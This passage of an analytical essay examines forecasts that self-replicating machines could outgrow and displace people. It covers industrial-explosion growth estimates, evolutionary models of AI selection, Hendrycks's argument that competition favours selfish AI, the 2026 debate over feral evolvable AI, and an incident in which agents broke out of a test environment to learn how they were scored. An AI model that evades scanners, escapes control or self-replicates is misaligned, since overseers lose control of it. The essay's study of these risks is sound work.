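Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate that speed in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough. They expect AI to automate mental work first and then physical production, in three stages. In the first stage, AI would direct human workers, watching them through cameras and advising them from moment to moment. Better work by individuals might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10.

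Robots then replace the workers, including those who make robots. Factories make the parts for one another's machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Butler described a similar kind of collective reproduction among machines in *Erewhon*. In the final stage, the machines shrink towards the scale of atoms, because small things are generally quicker to build.

The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two calculations to estimate how quickly self-replicating robots could double their number with present physical technology. One is based on American manufacturers, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the manufacturers' stock of them would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times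 as fast.

The other calculation starts from a manual worker's pay of $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock works three times as many hours, and if it is also twice as productive, its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that figure holds only if the robot's makers can spread the price of their factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, new factories must pay for themselves much sooner, and building them quickly costs extra. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper mental labour brings it back to about one. The appendix nevertheless concludes more loosely that the first doubling times would probably be "on the order of a few years".

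Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doubling time to shrink, because costs fall as producers gain experience (Wright's law). They think robots would double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If we use the middle value of three and assume the first doubling takes a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and so on. The total stays under six years, however many doublings there are.

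That would mean infinitely many robots after six years, so something has to stop the process. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the limit would be energy. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth could run about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people had built, which leaves room for 30 doublings. By then the doubling time would be a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on their middle one, and less than a second on their fastest.

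No factory could double the world's robots in under a second, so the learning curve must stop holding before that point. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate a more believable maximum growth rate. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. These animals prove that physics allows fast replication, but they only have to produce more of themselves, from food that other organisms have made, while robots would also have to build industrial plant such as steelworks.

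### An estimate from input-output tables

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) uses more detailed data from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder combines these with separate figures for equipment and how fast it wears out to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if machines did all the work.

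A version with one industry shows the method. Let a be the share of output that the industry uses up as materials, k the equipment it needs for each unit of yearly output, and d the fraction of equipment that wears out each year. Whatever remains after buying materials and replacing worn equipment goes into expansion, so the growth rate is

g = (1 − a)/k − d.

If a is 0.3, k is 1 and d is 0.1, then g is 0.6 a year and the industry doubles in ln 2/0.6 years, or about 14 months. For many industries the equation becomes

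x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where x lists every industry's output and the tables A, D and K give the materials, replacements and equipment that each one needs from the others. The solution is the highest g that all the industries can sustain together. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, since he also worked out this problem.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the method to 398 industries, using tables from 2017. The figures below are doubling times in years. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

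| Costs included | Plants run as now | Wartime shifts | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials only | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Poorer ores and a shift from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to human consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

This growth is far faster than today's because the supply of workers limits the present economy. A new factory is of little use without people to staff it, so most output goes to consumption. If factories could also produce their workers, nearly all output could go into expansion.

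Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and uses Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for matching a brain. At that rate, an eight-chip server replaces about 130 workers. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the 1.2 years in the table become 2.1. But Carlsmith's mechanistic range extends to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At that rate, the same $425,000 spent on the server and data centre replaces between one and two workers and takes nearly five years to earn back at Binder's wage of $70,000. The estimate therefore changes fairly little with the price of robots but more with the computing needed to match a brain, unless better software or chips reduce the cost.

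Today's economy also could not start growing at the maximum rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. Machinery is 1.1 per cent of American output and would have to be about 17 per cent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows this transition industry by industry. If half of output goes to investment and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

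The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that different production methods could shorten doubling times to four to eight months, using only methods that industry has already used. Robots need no offices, and equipment that only has to last a few years can be cheaper. Some methods from 1947 would also become attractive again, because they used a lot of labor and little equipment, and robots would make labor cheap.

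Energy also limits growth. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it, and an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than they can supply the energy to make more panels. With present solar technology, electricity generation takes about 1.6 years to make up for everything that goes into it. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* outlines thin, short-lived panels that would allow energy supply to double in ten days to a month. But Binder concedes that robots and silicon chips need longer supply chains, which might limit growth more than energy does.

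### Objections to the estimates

The chip problem is also the main technical objection to Binder's estimate of yearly doubling. One commenter on the series doubts that extra spending could quickly expand such a complicated industry. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so the economy could build extra chip-making capacity early. He acknowledges that one of the larger sectors might contain a hidden bottleneck.

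This is a serious gap because the tables measure closure in dollars. A component worth 0.01 per cent of output barely affects the calculated growth rate, but its absence can stop an industry. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, although the country imports the machines that print its most advanced chips. The world makes everything it uses, so the calculation describes a replicating world economy better than a replicating country, and a replicating factory least well.

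Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, since those whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining ones. That is just over four doublings, after which growth depends on the supply of people. Binder expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then, but this is a separate forecast.

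Raw materials are a weaker objection, at least for the first few doublings. Binder calculates that mining costs for most metals would at most double or triple, and mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold, so further growth would need other energy sources. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one defender argues that materials have never held back growth, so sceptics must explain why they would start now. But past economies took decades to double, which gave miners time to open new deposits.

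Another commenter on Binder's series asks who would want all this output, since nobody buys a car every other day. Others reply that rival states in an arms race could use any amount of production, and that automated factories could keep expanding even without consumer demand. The second reply assumes that people have lost control of the factories or have chosen to let them grow.

Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder assumes that machines can already reproduce without human labour, as Bodmer requires, and calculates how fast they would then multiply.

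## Whether machines would be designed, bred or naturally selected

Even if machines could multiply without human labour, the succession forecast would depend on which machines multiplied. Its advocates draw on two different processes, design and natural selection. They expect machines to improve quickly because engineers, or the machines themselves, make each change deliberately. They also expect machines that take more resources to outnumber those that take less.

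Designers choose a machine's traits, which may include obedience. Natural selection can produce creatures that serve nobody else, such as parasites, but it usually works slowly because most random changes are useless or harmful. The forecast assumes that machines will improve as quickly as design allows and become as ruthless as natural selection can make them, but the same process may not produce both.

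### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the American biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions:

- variation: the individuals in a population differ
- inheritance: offspring resemble their parents
- differing reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others

The conditions don't refer to genes or life, so they can apply to machines. The table shows whether they hold for AI models, AI agents (models combined with the instructions, tools and memory they need to carry out tasks) and robots.

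| | Variation | Inheritance | Differing reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Developers use different data, designs and training methods | New models reuse the methods, and often the settings, of old ones | Popular models get more copies and more successors |
| AI agents | Instructions, tools, memory and code differ | Users copy an agent exactly or edit it | Users run and adapt some agents far more than others |
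| Robots | Bodies and software differ | Factories follow a stored design | Manufacturers build more of what sells |

All three satisfy the conditions, but people still do most of the copying. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* points out that even researchers who evolve robots in the laboratory design the replicator by hand. The thing that reproduces might also be a person or firm together with its AI. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* covers a related subject.

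A formula published by the geneticist George Price, also in 1970, gives the size of the resulting change. If copies inherit a trait exactly, then

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is an individual's trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average number of copies, and the covariance Cov(w, z) measures how far the trait and the number of copies rise together. Suppose that 90 agents are docile and leave two copies each, while ten are evasive and leave three. The next generation has 180 docile agents and 30 evasive ones, so the evasive share rises from 10 per cent to 14.3 per cent. The formula gives the same increase: 0.09/2.1, or 4.3 percentage points.

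A population of machines that meets Lewontin's conditions will change, whether customers order the extra copies or the machines make them in secret. Whether it becomes ruthless depends on why some machines leave more copies than others.

### Copying errors and where variation comes from

Inheritance also has to be accurate enough for selection to preserve anything. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate. Suppose that a message has L symbols and that each has a probability u of coming out wrong when something copies it. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Suppose also that the original message makes σ (sigma) copies for every one that its mutants make on average. It then survives only if σe^(−uL) is greater than 1, which means that

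L < ln σ / u.

This limit is the error threshold. In a longer message, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them.

For example, *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, gives an error rate of one in 100,000 letters for copying DNA before proofreading and repair. If the original copies itself ten times as fast as its mutants, ln σ is 2.3 and the limit is 230,000 letters. The genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million. Proofreading and repair reduce errors to one in 10 billion letters or fewer, which raises the limit to at least 23 billion, several times the length of the human genome.

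Computers are far below the threshold. If a model's file has 16 trillion bits and a computer miscopies one bit in 10¹⁵, each copy will have 0.016 errors on average, so about 98 copies in 100 will be perfect. The computer can detect nearly all the others with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, and then copy the file again.

If machines copy themselves very accurately, there may be too little variation for selection to work on. Boudry and Friederich give the example of most computer viruses, which reproduce without mutating. A machine could even use checksums to prevent its descendants from ever changing, although a different line of machines might then overtake them.

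Most variation therefore has to come from designers or from machines that rewrite themselves. Deliberate changes can be much larger than mutations and are more likely to work. But if engineers redesign a system from scratch, or borrow parts from a dozen competitors, it is harder to tell which features the system inherited and from which parent. Boudry and Friederich think this makes natural selection a poorer description of AI. Hendrycks, the AI safety researcher whose argument they criticise, treats fast development as many small steps in a short time, each preserving some resemblance. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a new model may use most of its predecessor's training methods but none of its settings.

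### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI

The best-known argument that evolution will make AI dangerous comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It has six steps:

1. There will be many different AI agents, because companies, armies and individuals want them for different purposes.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers adapt and imitate what works.
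3. Some agents will spread more than others. Being useful helps an agent spread, but so does seeming useful, being hard to switch off or gaining influence.
4. Competition will make selection strong. A company that checks every decision will lose to one that lets its AI act alone, so people will give up more control than they would like.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the processes that make animals altruistic will not make AIs altruistic towards people.
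6. The most influential AIs will therefore be selfish, and people may lose control of the future.

Few people dispute the steps about variation, resemblance and spread, which amount to Lewontin's conditions. The claims about competition and selfishness are more controversial.

Hendrycks illustrates competition with two instructions that a company might give its AI: "don't break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the looser instruction can do everything the stricter one can, and can also cheat when that is profitable. If a fraud earns $1 million and the company has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, any fine above $20 million makes the fraud unprofitable on average. Competition favours the agent with the looser instruction only where fines are too low or detection is too rare.

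Hendrycks then considers why AIs might be kind to people anyway:

- Reciprocity means helping those who can return the favour. It would stop protecting people once they had nothing to offer.
- Kin selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Between a person and a program, r is effectively zero.
- Group selection favours groups that cooperate, but a group made up entirely of AIs might outcompete one that includes people.
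- Moral reasoning would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, if those truths are good for people, and if AIs act on them.

These are good reasons not to rely on kindness from machines that no longer need people. But reciprocity could matter for a long time, because machines still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Until an AI could meet nearly all of these needs without people, harming its suppliers would also harm the AI.

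Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly, as behaviour that spreads an agent's information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that does someone's job and leaves them unemployed can count as selfish. Such an AI might still shut down whenever its owner asked, so the spread of this kind of selfishness would not mean that machines will fight for their own survival.

### Domestication as an alternative

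Boudry and Friederich accept that AI satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He begins with the minimal definition, which includes the breeding of dogs and cattle. He then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody plans which individuals reproduce.

Boudry and Friederich's alternative borrows from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that evolution can be more Darwinian or less so along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how far their success depends on their own features, and whether small changes usually have small effects. Boudry and Friederich add the degree of intelligent direction, which they consider the most important difference between AI and wild organisms. Intelligent agents can direct variation, by choosing which changes to try, or selection,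 by choosing which results to keep. Directing selection matters more, because random mutations can still produce a gentle animal if the breeder keeps only the gentle ones.

Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating, so many breeds are docile even though they evolved through intense selection. Boudry and Friederich say that AI is domesticated in the same sense, since GPT-5 did not come from varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself competing in the wild. But a domesticated system can still be dangerous. Breeders made some dogs more vicious, and an army could select AI weapons for how well they kill.

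Hendrycks had already rejected the distinction. He argues that competition leaves people little real choice over which AIs they select, so their decisions reflect competitive pressure rather than human values. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. Airlines lose passengers after accidents, and regulators can punish unsafe carriers. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that helped bankrupt Pan Am.

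These examples show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous, but they may be a poor guide to AI. An air crash is easy to notice and investigate, while an AI's owner may never find out that it gave misleading advice. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor and that its inner workings are harder to understand. They reply that farmers bred plants for thousands of years without understanding genetics, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

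Breeders can also select only for what they can measure. Hendrycks warns that if people reward an AI for answers that sound right, they may end up with one that tells them what they want to hear. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI which deliberately hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good reply to the story of a scheming AI, but it does not cover flattery, which needs no hidden motive and can increase gradually because the people doing the selecting like it.

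### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The method of selection affects what evolves. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990, small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. The system introduced random errors and deleted programs when memory filled up, but nobody scored the programs for usefulness. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes the results. Parasites evolved that saved space by omitting some of the copying instructions and using their neighbours' instead. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites appeared that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also evolved, followed by cheats that took advantage of them.

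Tierra is good evidence that ruthless behaviour can arise without intelligence or a designer who intends it. But its programs never came close to being intelligent, and they could run only in the special environment Ray built for them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves programs that write software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one agent, which used an existing language model to edit code. The system then repeated four steps:

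1. It chose a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raised an agent's chances, and having many children already lowered them.
2. The parent examined its own test results and proposed an improvement.
3. The parent edited its own code to create a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks, and the system added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, and the gains came from changes such as better editing tools and making several attempts at a problem. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed, which showed that the improved agents were better at improving themselves.

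People chose the tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its agents could not change the rule for selecting parents, so evolution in the system favours agents that score well on tasks people care about. Purposeful changes produced an editing tool within 80 attempts, far too few for random mutation to invent one. The run took about two weeks. At that rate a million attempts would take about 480 years, although running more of them in parallel would shorten this at extra cost. Hendrycks's picture of many AI generations passing within minutes fits tiny programs better than agents that need hours of testing.

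Later systems give the agents more control. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. People still set the tests, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. However, preliminary trials explored improving that rule automatically.

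People can keep control of artificial evolution even when the test that candidates must pass also evolves. *Creativity in Evolution* describes experiments in which algorithms evolved together with the problems they had to solve, each making the other harder to beat. The competition produced better algorithms, but within a game that the researchers had defined.

The source of the changes and the method of selection can combine in four ways:

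| | People decide what gets copied | The environment decides what persists |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly random changes | Traditional dog breeding | Tierra |
| Mostly purposeful changes | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-rewriting AI that has gone feral |

Machines would evolve quickly and also become ruthless, as in the succession forecast, only if they redesigned themselves and nobody controlled which of them spread. Boudry and Friederich doubt that very intelligent machines would let blind selection shape them when they could plan their own development. But a machine can plan only for itself and the descendants it controls, so if several independent lines of machines compete, none of them decides which line wins.

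### The 2026 debate over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable" AI, meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, this evolution could follow a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, or an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

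They think that even the breeder scenario is risky. Farmers breed cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an organism does not have to be intelligent to do harm. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals even though it has no brain. *Robot Evolution* makes a similar point about physical robots, which could be dangerous in large groups even if they were only as intelligent as animals.

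The announcement also warns that imperfect control selects for whatever can escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one in a million copies of a feral program can partly evade a scanner. Each scan deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply at equal rates. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies grows 50-fold with every scan, so after four scans 86 per cent of the copies are evasive.

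Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he condensed into a letter to PNAS. He points out that chess programs have become far better than any person without becoming harder to control. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a chess program can only choose moves, while companies give AI agents access to computers, money and other people's data.

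The PNAS paper had also objected that nobody controls the copying of models that anyone can download. Companies may select for docility, but later users may prefer models that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry considers this breeding by many people, like the development of dogs and crops in the Middle Ages. He argues that even a criminal who selects a model for fraud chooses its traits on purpose. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but with so many breeders, no single one can stop a dangerous variety. The institute's announcement calls for "absolute and complete" central control of AI reproduction, which would be hard to achieve when people have already downloaded models.

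In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that possible catastrophe justifies precautions before the science is certain. They cite the tests in which AI systems copied themselves as evidence that a route to the ecosystem scenario already exists. They also say that breeders will have to judge complex AIs by behaviour alone, which makes rare failures hard to find. Arithmetic supports this last point, since a system that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still fail as often as three times in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, it would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses.

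Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that judging by behaviour is nothing new, since dog breeders did so for thousands of years. He adds that precaution also causes harm, such as the extra air pollution that resulted from opposition to nuclear power. He also denies that today's models deceive people in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works, but a language model that has learned to write like a deceptive person doesn't get copied more as a result. This argument holds only if deception has no effect on which models people keep. Boudry says AI companies retrain deceptive models, which would select against deception, but companies can do this only when they notice the deception.

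The two sides still agree on a good deal. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves, and he expects some to go feral eventually anyway. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is reasonable for programs that need computers run by people, but machines that could maintain themselves would not depend on a host in the same way.

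### What would show that people had lost control of selection

The distinction between breeding and feral evolution is of little practical use unless someone can tell which is happening. In a further letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can create copies of itself or start new instances
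- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether anything can change them, such as retraining or self-modification
- whether rewards, popularity or survival favour some versions over others
- whether it has access to outside resources, such as cloud computers or robots

They want developers to keep lineage records listing where each version's components came from. They also want strict limits, including bans on unsupervised deployment and on AIs buying their own cloud computing. These proposals would help investigators reconstruct an AI's ancestry. But the five properties indicate whether a system could evolve, not who does the selecting. The Darwin Gödel Machine has most of them, yet its designers control which agents reproduce.

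Clear evidence of feral evolution would be a heritable trait that became more common over several generations of unauthorised copies while people were trying to eliminate it. For example, investigators might find that 2 per cent of an escaped agent's copies could hide from scanners in January and 60 per cent in June. They would have to rule out a person releasing improved versions, and they would want to see the same change in separate lineages in case the first was luck. The evidence would be stronger if the trait made the agent worse at every task people wanted it to do, because customers would then have no reason to choose it.

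Escape alone is weaker evidence of evolution. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident showed that OpenAI had lost control of what its agents were doing. It would have been evolution only if the agents had left altered copies of themselves and the alterations had affected how many of those copies survived.

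People could also lose control of selection without any machine escaping. AI systems already do some of the research at AI companies, and they might come to choose which successors to train while managers approve every choice. A search for unauthorised copies would miss this, because every copy would have been approved. A better test would be for managers to reject some of the AI's choices, including profitable ones, and see whether the company stops making those versions.

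## From faster growth to the replacement of biological life

Machines that people no longer control threaten biological life only if they take something it needs. Moravec's 1978 prediction that the ratio of people to machines would approach zero does not show that machines would take anything life needs, because it concerns only rates of expansion. He reasoned that societies face evolutionary pressure just as organisms do, so the fastest-growing communities would come to dominate. He expected these communities to have the fewest people per machine, because he regarded people as "a parasitic drag" on growth.

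### A shrinking share

Suppose people and machines start out equal in number, and the number of machines doubles every year while the number of people stays the same. After n years the human share of the total is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is about a thousandth after 10 years and a millionth after 20. The share falls even though the human population is unchanged and nobody has been harmed.

A similar calculation shows how much of a drag people would be. Let M be a community's machines and H its people, whose number is fixed. Let g be the rate at which the machines would multiply if they had nobody to support, and c the number of new machines that the community gives up each year to support one person. Then

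dM/dt = gM − cH.

Suppose a community starts with one machine per person and spends half of its initial growth on supporting people (c = g/2). If machines alone would double every year, this community has about 524,000 machines per person after 20 years. A community that started with the same number of machines but no people has twice as many by then, which puts it one year ahead. Its lead never exceeds one year, because supporting the same people takes a shrinking share of the output.

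The result is different if people's consumption grows with the economy. If it always reduces the growth rate by a tenth, their community is a quarter the size of its rival after 20 years and a thousandth the size after a century. Binder estimates that human consumption would lengthen the doubling time of automated industry from 1.5 years to 3. The drag Moravec describes is therefore serious only if people expect to get richer as fast as the machines multiply. Supporting everyone at a fixed standard of living, even a very high one, would soon cost almost nothing by comparison.

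### When machines would exclude people

The standard model of competition for shared resources comes from the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on it separately between the world wars. For H people and M machines, it is

dH/dt = rH(1 − (H + aM)/K)

dM/dt = sM(1 − (M + bH)/L).

K is the number of people that the available resources could support if there were no machines, and L is the number of machines they could support if there were no people. The growth rates of people and machines when resources are plentiful are r and s. How much each machine takes from people's supplies is measured by a, and how much each person takes from the machines' supplies is measured by b. If a is 0.1, ten machines use as much of people's supplies as one person does.

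Machines drive people to extinction, whatever the starting numbers, if

aL > K and bK < L.

The first inequality means a full population of machines uses more than all the resources people live on. The second means a full population of people still leaves room for machines to increase. If aL is less than K and bK is less than L, people and machines both survive.

Suppose that the Earth could support 10 billion people or 100 billion machines, and that b is 1. If a is 0.05, the populations settle at about 5.3 billion people and 94.7 billion machines. If a is 0.2, the people die out. The growth rates r and s do not appear in the conditions, so they affect how long the process takes but not how it ends. The outcome depends on how far the needs of people and machines overlap and on how many machines the Earth can support. That limit could keep rising as machines learn to use poorer ores and new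 sources of energy, so a small overlap that is harmless at first could later become fatal to people.

In *Robot*, Moravec writes that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors" (quoted in Joy, 2000, *Why the future doesn't need us*). His example is South America, where he says northern mammals wiped out almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years of the continent joining North America. This overstates the losses, since about a hundred marsupial species still live there and one opossum species has spread north as far as Canada.

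Kelly drew the opposite lesson from nature. He argued that the world has some 2 million species because most new species fit in among the old ones. Inventing a new niche is much easier than taking over an occupied one, he said, and most extinctions have other causes, such as climate change or comets. But newcomers do sometimes displace established species, as when grey squirrels replaced red ones across much of Britain. Most animals depend on particular foods and climates, which limits how many others they can displace. Machines that could run on sunlight, uranium or coal in almost any climate would overlap with the niches of far more species than a typical newcomer does.

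### What machines would take from people and other life

People could lose most of the world's copper and silicon without going hungry, but they need land to grow food. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that area, at a typical year-round average of 10 watts per square metre, would supply 20 kilowatts. That could run more than 20 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain. If a chip's work were worth roughly as much as a person's, a landowner would earn far more from panels than from food.

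Machines could use deserts first, but at the growth rates in the forecast they would soon run out of desert. At the same output per square metre, solar panels over the whole Sahara would supply nearly five times the energy the world now uses. An energy supply that doubled every year would grow that much in a little over two years.

Nuclear power needs less land, but all its energy ends up as heat. After ten doublings of present energy use, the heat would equal about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would warm the planet by roughly 10 °C. Farming would fail in many places long before then. Putting the industry in space, as Moravec proposed, would avoid both problems.

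Wild plants and animals would face the same heat and loss of land as people, but they cannot buy land or vote. They would probably die out first, as species already do when people take their habitat. People might outlast them by growing food in sealed buildings.

Microbes would be much harder to displace. Some live kilometres down in rock on chemical energy instead of sunlight, and some grow in water hotter than 100 °C. They also recover quickly. *Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) gives about ten minutes as the shortest known doubling time of a cell. At that rate, a single survivor with enough food could have a million descendants in under three and a half hours. Machines would have little reason to sterilise deep rock, and their own pipes and tanks would give microbes new places to live.

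"Gray goo" would be a greater threat, because it could eat what microbes eat. Joy quotes the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's warning that it could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nobody has built anything like it. Without it, machines might replace humanity and most visible wildlife but leave much of biological life in place.

### Overtaking the world's DNA

Gillings and colleagues compare digital information with the information in living things. The world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes of digital data in 2014, roughly 500 times the amount needed to record the genome of every person alive. The DNA in all the cells on Earth totals about 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, or 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. Gillings and colleagues say digital storage grows by 30 to 38 per cent a year, and calculate that it will match this total in about 110 years. That estimate corresponds to 38 per cent growth. At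 30 per cent, it would take about 135 years.

The amount of digital information could grow to match the amount stored in DNA without any organism losing a gene. Saving a film on a disk, for example, takes nothing from soil bacteria. Gillings and colleagues themselves point out that digital replicators compete to be copied and do not compete for resources in quite the way organisms do.

But digital storage requires material. A one-terabyte memory card weighs about a quarter of a gram, so at that density 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes of storage would weigh more than twice as much as the oceans. Storage would have to become far denser to overtake DNA without harming life. To tell whether life would lose anything, a forecaster needs to know how much material and energy each byte will use, and a curve of total bytes doesn't show this.

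### How far trade, ownership and law would protect people

In *Robot*, Moravec expected robot industries competing with one another to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live.

One reply is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 meals or 1,000 circuit boards, while a person can make one meal or one board. In the time it takes to make one meal, the machine could make ten boards, but the person could make only one. If the person cooks and trades each meal to the machine for five boards, both gain.

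The principle guarantees that trade is worthwhile, but not that people can earn a living from it. If a machine rents for $1 an hour and makes 100 meals in that time, nobody will pay a person more than a cent to make one. Wages could stay high while machines were scarce and expensive to rent, but factories that can build more machines would end the scarcity. People's work could then be worth too little to live on, as happened with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some work, but it no longer covered the cost of keeping them.

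Unlike horses, people can own land and machines. Someone who keeps a millionth of an economy while it grows a thousandfold becomes a thousand times richer, and can afford land at a thousand times the price. Ownership therefore protects people better than wages do, but only if they already have property. Owners who spend much of their income would also see their share shrink, because others would reinvest more. Property is also worth something only while somebody enforces the owner's claim to it.

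Taxes could support people without property. Moravec wrote in *Robot* that governments could use them to keep people "in high style on the fruits of robot labor", perhaps for a long time. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, the science-fiction writer Charles Platt reported that Moravec wanted to tax automated corporations and pay everyone a pension from birth. The corporations' programming would include the law, and law-abiding companies would suppress any that broke it. Platt objected in their interview that machines built to compete would look for loopholes, just as companies do now. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said that designing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

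Moravec thought the laws would fail in space. Corporations would move work to the asteroid belt, where materials are plentiful and there are no regulations. If a parent company then went bankrupt, its machines would be left unsupervised. They would compete and evolve, use up the material around them and eventually turn to the Earth. He told Platt that humanity would not last long after that, although he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". This scenario requires an asteroid factory with complete closure. Until machines achieve that, governments could stop their growth by withholding supplies.

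Rivalry between governments is a more immediate weakness. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, started from this point in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he argued that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable. His premises are that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

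The last premise is the weakest, because the most intelligent people are not usually the most powerful. Also, gaining resources leaves others worse off only when there isn't enough for everyone. Rivalry would not force governments to abandon their citizens either. In the drag model, a state that supported a fixed population at a fixed standard of living ended up only a year behind a state with no people, though a year could still be decisive in a war.

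### Gradual loss of influence

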